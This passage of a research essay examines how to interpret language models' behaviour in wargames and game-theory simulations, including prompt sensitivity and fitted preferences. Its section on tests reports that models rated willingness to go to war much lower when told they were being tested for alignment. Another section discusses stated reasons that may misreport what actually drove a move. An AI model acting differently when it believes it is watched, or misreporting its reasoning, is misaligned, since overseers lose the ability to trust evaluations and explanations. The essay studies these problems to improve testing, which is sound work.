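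Like the calculating policy, the researcher can only choose among the types on a list, and some models may follow a rule that nobody would think to list. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game, and none of the four scripts has a rule tied to the calendar.

### Predicting games the model has not played

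Adding more scripts to the list does not fully solve the problem, because someone who has seen ten moves can always write a rule that fits all ten. A rule chosen from one set of games is more convincing if it predicts the model's moves in another. The new games should include different scenarios as well as different seeds, since otherwise the rule may only describe how the model reacts to one story.

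The policy's predictions should also be compared with a baseline that always guesses the model's most common move. If a model escalates in 90% of its moves, the hawk predicts 90% of them correctly, but so does the baseline. A rule that explains the model's behaviour should also predict when the other 10% will occur.

Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tried this kind of forecast. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in game-theory scenarios. Their method uses a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to predict what it does in others. They measured its success with R², which compares the errors of the forecast with those of simply guessing the average:

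R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors / sum of squared deviations from the average)

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and one no better than always guessing the average has an R² of 0. The method reached 0.51 on average and 0.70 at best. If a model's cooperation rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an R² of 0.51 leaves a typical error of about 21 points. That accuracy is useful given so few calibration scenarios, but it is far too low to predict a single decision about a nuclear strike.

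Two other findings by Za and colleagues complicate the use of scripts. Models seemed to cooperate more with copies of themselves, but they cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own. If both players will make the same move, cooperating is better even in a single round, because each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The calculating policy described earlier does not account for this, because it treats the opponent's behaviour as independent of its own current choice. A model that cooperates with its copy may therefore be calculating on a different assumption rather than acting like a dove.

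The models also responded in opposite ways to identical instructions to be rational. Such an instruction is a poor substitute for a calculating script.

### Fitting preferences to the Greenland games

A researcher can look for the payoffs that would make a calculating policy behave like the model, instead of comparing the model with a fixed calculating policy. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, the May 2026 study of the dispute over Greenland, does this for eight models, which played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. Each of the six players chose one of eight actions in each of five rounds, for a total of 108,120 recorded actions.

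The method, called inverse game theory, uses these choices to estimate how much weight a model gives to five things: its own material gain (α), returning good or bad treatment (β), avoiding unequal outcomes (γ), respecting norms (δ) and keeping its commitments (η). For example, a model that often chooses military posturing may receive a high weight on material gain, while one that often appeals to international institutions may receive a high weight on norms.

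These weights say more than an escalation rate, but different weights can produce the same choice. In the study's three-player theoretical game, the United States should refrain from coercion if

3β + 4γ > α

With α = 1, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, the left side is 1.7, so the United States refrains. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.35, the left side is also 1.7, so a researcher can't tell from this decision whether the United States cares more about reciprocity or equality. That requires other situations in which the two motives lead to different actions, just as telling tit-for-tat from the dove requires a planted defection.

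Beliefs cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a successful seizure is worth 10, a failed one is worth 0, and breaking the norm against seizure subtracts δ. A model that expects a 50% chance of success refrains only if δ is above 5, but one that expects a 10% chance refrains if δ is above 1. Someone who sees only that the model refrained could mistake a low expectation of success for respect for the norm.

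All eight models escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. The study had predicted this, and if each model were equally likely to move either way, the chance of all eight moving in the predicted direction would be 1 in 256. In the English-language games, emphasising international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to the baseline. A good test of the fitted weights would be to estimate them from the baseline games alone and see whether they predict both changes.

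The weights on power also differed systematically between the models of Chinese origin and the Western ones. With only eight models, one or two unusual ones could account for much of that difference. Budget limits prevented the researchers from completing the full simulation, so some models may have been run on more seeds or conditions than others. Comparisons between models are therefore safest on the seeds and conditions they share.

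A more basic reason to doubt that one set of weights describes a model is that its moves can depend on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number changes none of the four scripts' moves. The hawk, the dove and tit-for-tat ignore payoffs, and the calculating policy's best option stays the best. *More at Stake* (2026) found that scale did affect how language models played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini did the opposite. A researcher who fitted preferences at one scale would have misjudged these two models at the other.

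### The same model in prose, bullets and a table

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, published in May, found that the layout of a persona prompt could change GPT-5.2's cooperation by 76 percentage points and DeepSeek's by only 1. Both figures come from games between two copies of the same model. Their October study, the source of the earlier GPT-5.2 example, used matched seeds and compared prose, bullets and a table. This is the largest shift in cooperation that each kind of change produced between two copies, in percentage points:

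| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layout of the persona** | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| **Wording of the game's instructions** | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| **Presentation of past moves** | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The 7.7 figure for DeepSeek is the largest gap between any two of the three layouts. The 1-point figure in the May paper is the effect of changing from prose to bullets, the same change that moved GPT-5.2 by 76 points.

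In the May paper, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round against the dove when the persona was in a table than when it was in prose. Cooperating with a dove earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so a gap of 2.00 is possible only if the model essentially always cooperated with the prose version and essentially always defected with the table version. With the bulleted version it earned 1.46 points less than with the table, so it defected about 27% of the time. On a scale from dove (0) to hawk (1), the same model with the same goal scored 0 with prose, 0.27 with bullets and 1 with a table.

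Matched seeds don't protect against bias from the prompt, because every pair of games uses the same one. They make the estimated difference between the model and the dove more precise, but only for that prompt. League and Dawson compare repeatedly testing one model to weighing a steak while the butcher's thumb is on the scale, and the comparison also applies to repeatedly using one prompt.

Suppose the difference between a model and the dove varies across equally reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the paired games have the variance of 320 used earlier. With 150 pairs of games, the standard error of the average difference is:

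| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| **1 prompt, 150 pairs** | √(400 + 320/150) ≈ 20.1 |
| **10 prompts, 15 pairs each** | √(400/10 + 320/150) ≈ 6.5 |
| **30 prompts, 5 pairs each** | √(400/30 + 320/150) ≈ 3.9 |

Running infinitely many games with the single prompt would still leave an error of 20 points. The number of prompts matters much more here than the number of seeds. The difference would probably be smaller for a model like DeepSeek V3.2.

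Some prompt changes should affect the result. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that are part of what a study is about from changes that should be irrelevant to it. Giving one state an explicit objective is a change of the first kind, while putting that objective in bullets is of the second. They recommend choosing the variations, and deciding how much change in the outcome would undermine the conclusion, before looking at the results. They also recommend testing several model families before making claims about language models in general.

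### When the model knows it is a test

A prompt can also reveal why someone is asking. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 current models played the leader of a country and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described each of five factors as low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then did the same with one extra sentence at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

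That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. A dove would answer 0 and a hawk 100 with or without the sentence, so the average rating moved from 0.21 to 0.07 on a scale from dove (0) to hawk (1). All 20 models gave lower ratings. The drop ranged from 5.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 26.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose average fell almost to zero.

The models also seemed to follow a different rule with the sentence than without it. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, and civilian victims on those of the other three. With it, civilian victims came first for 12 models. After adjusting for the narrower range of ratings, Chupilkin found that the effect of success fell by about a third and that of domestic support by about half, while the average effect of civilian victims showed no clear change. The new ranking therefore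 didn't arise mainly because the models gave civilian victims more weight. A calculating policy fitted to the ratings from the openly labelled test would have the wrong payoffs for the other condition.

The experiment doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone. The extra sentence mentions human values as well as a test, so a model might respond to it as a request to take those values seriously. The condition without the sentence also doesn't show how the models would behave in real use, because a model may treat a list of five facts marked "low" or "high" as an exercise without being told it is one. The gap between behavior in a test and in real use could therefore be larger or smaller than 13 points.

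*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovarik, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations have to allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. Suppose a model would escalate in 40% of real crises but in only 5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, its measured escalation rate would be 8.5%. Running more seeds would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 40%. Varying the scenario's realism would give some warning, because if the escalation rate rises with realism, it is probably higher still in real crises.

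### Do the stated reasons explain the moves?

Most crisis simulations require models to explain their decisions, but the explanations may not reveal the strategy accurately. League and Dawson list inconsistent and falsely reported reasoning among the known problems of language-model players, and Chupilkin cites earlier research in which explanations left out cues that had affected the answer. Layout is probably one such cue, since GPT-5.2 treated a dove very differently when its persona came in a table but probably would not give the table as its reason.

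A researcher can test a model's stated reason for a move by changing the thing it refers to. Suppose a model launches a strike on turn 12 and explains that time is running out. The researcher restores the game to the start of that turn and asks for the move ten times with the deadline in place and ten times with it removed from the prompt and the rules. If the model launches nine times out of ten either way, the deadline did not make the difference. If it launches nine times with the deadline and once without it, the explanation was at least partly right.

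Chupilkin's design would allow the same check on a larger scale. The models returned only a number, but a repeat of the experiment could also prompt the models for the fact that mattered most. If the response is civilian victims, the model's rating should change more when the number of civilian victims goes from low to high than when the probability of success does.

A model's written reasons can be useful even if they don't fully explain how it works. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues interrupted DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, its beliefs about the opponent helped to predict its later choice of move. Researchers could test written reasons the same way as scripts, by checking whether people who have read them predict the next move better than people who have seen only the history. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) argues that behaviour resembling free-riding or the enforcement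 of norms reflects patterns learned in training, not genuine intentions. Predicting a crisis doesn't require settling that question, because a model that reliably retaliates is dangerous to provoke whether or not it has intentions.

### Finding failures and establishing safety

*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) discusses language models in open-ended wargames, where players are not limited to a fixed list of moves. Matlin and Riedl (2026) argue that wargames can expose a model's failures but cannot establish that it is safe. Statistically, a model that never uses nuclear weapons in 280 games could still have a true rate of about 1% in games of that kind, since the upper end of a 95% interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of games. A system with a 1% failure rate would have a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 crises.

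Even that calculation assumes that real crises resemble the simulated ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. Running more games narrows the interval but doesn't support either assumption.

A failure is stronger evidence because one example shows that something can happen, but it still needs interpretation. If a dove in the same seat also ends up in a nuclear war, the cause may be the accident rule or the opponent. If a calculating policy with reasonable payoffs also strikes, the scenario may have made striking the sensible choice. The clearest failures are those that no sensible script would produce, such as a strike by a model that is already winning and faces no threat.

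Payne is more optimistic, arguing that simulations with AI players can be a powerful tool for strategic analysis if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. This doesn't contradict Matlin and Riedl, because a simulation can be useful for analysis even if it can't certify a system as safe. For instance, if unexplained accidents caused more escalation than deadlines in a simulation, researchers could look for the same pattern in games with people.

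The calibration is less certain to hold at the top of the ladder, where it matters most. League and Dawson point out that nobody has fought a nuclear war of the kind these games depict, so there is no record of human decisions at that level. A model could match people closely in trade disputes and border clashes and still differ from them at the nuclear rungs.

Historical crises offer some data for the lower rungs, but a model may have memorized how they ended. League and Dawson suggest starting with the exact historical record and changing it a little at a time until the model stops repeating history. In the Napoleonic games, that would mean giving France fewer and fewer reasons to invade Russia. A human commander would presumably call off the campaign at some point, so a simulation in which France still invades in 1812 regardless is not yet calibrated.
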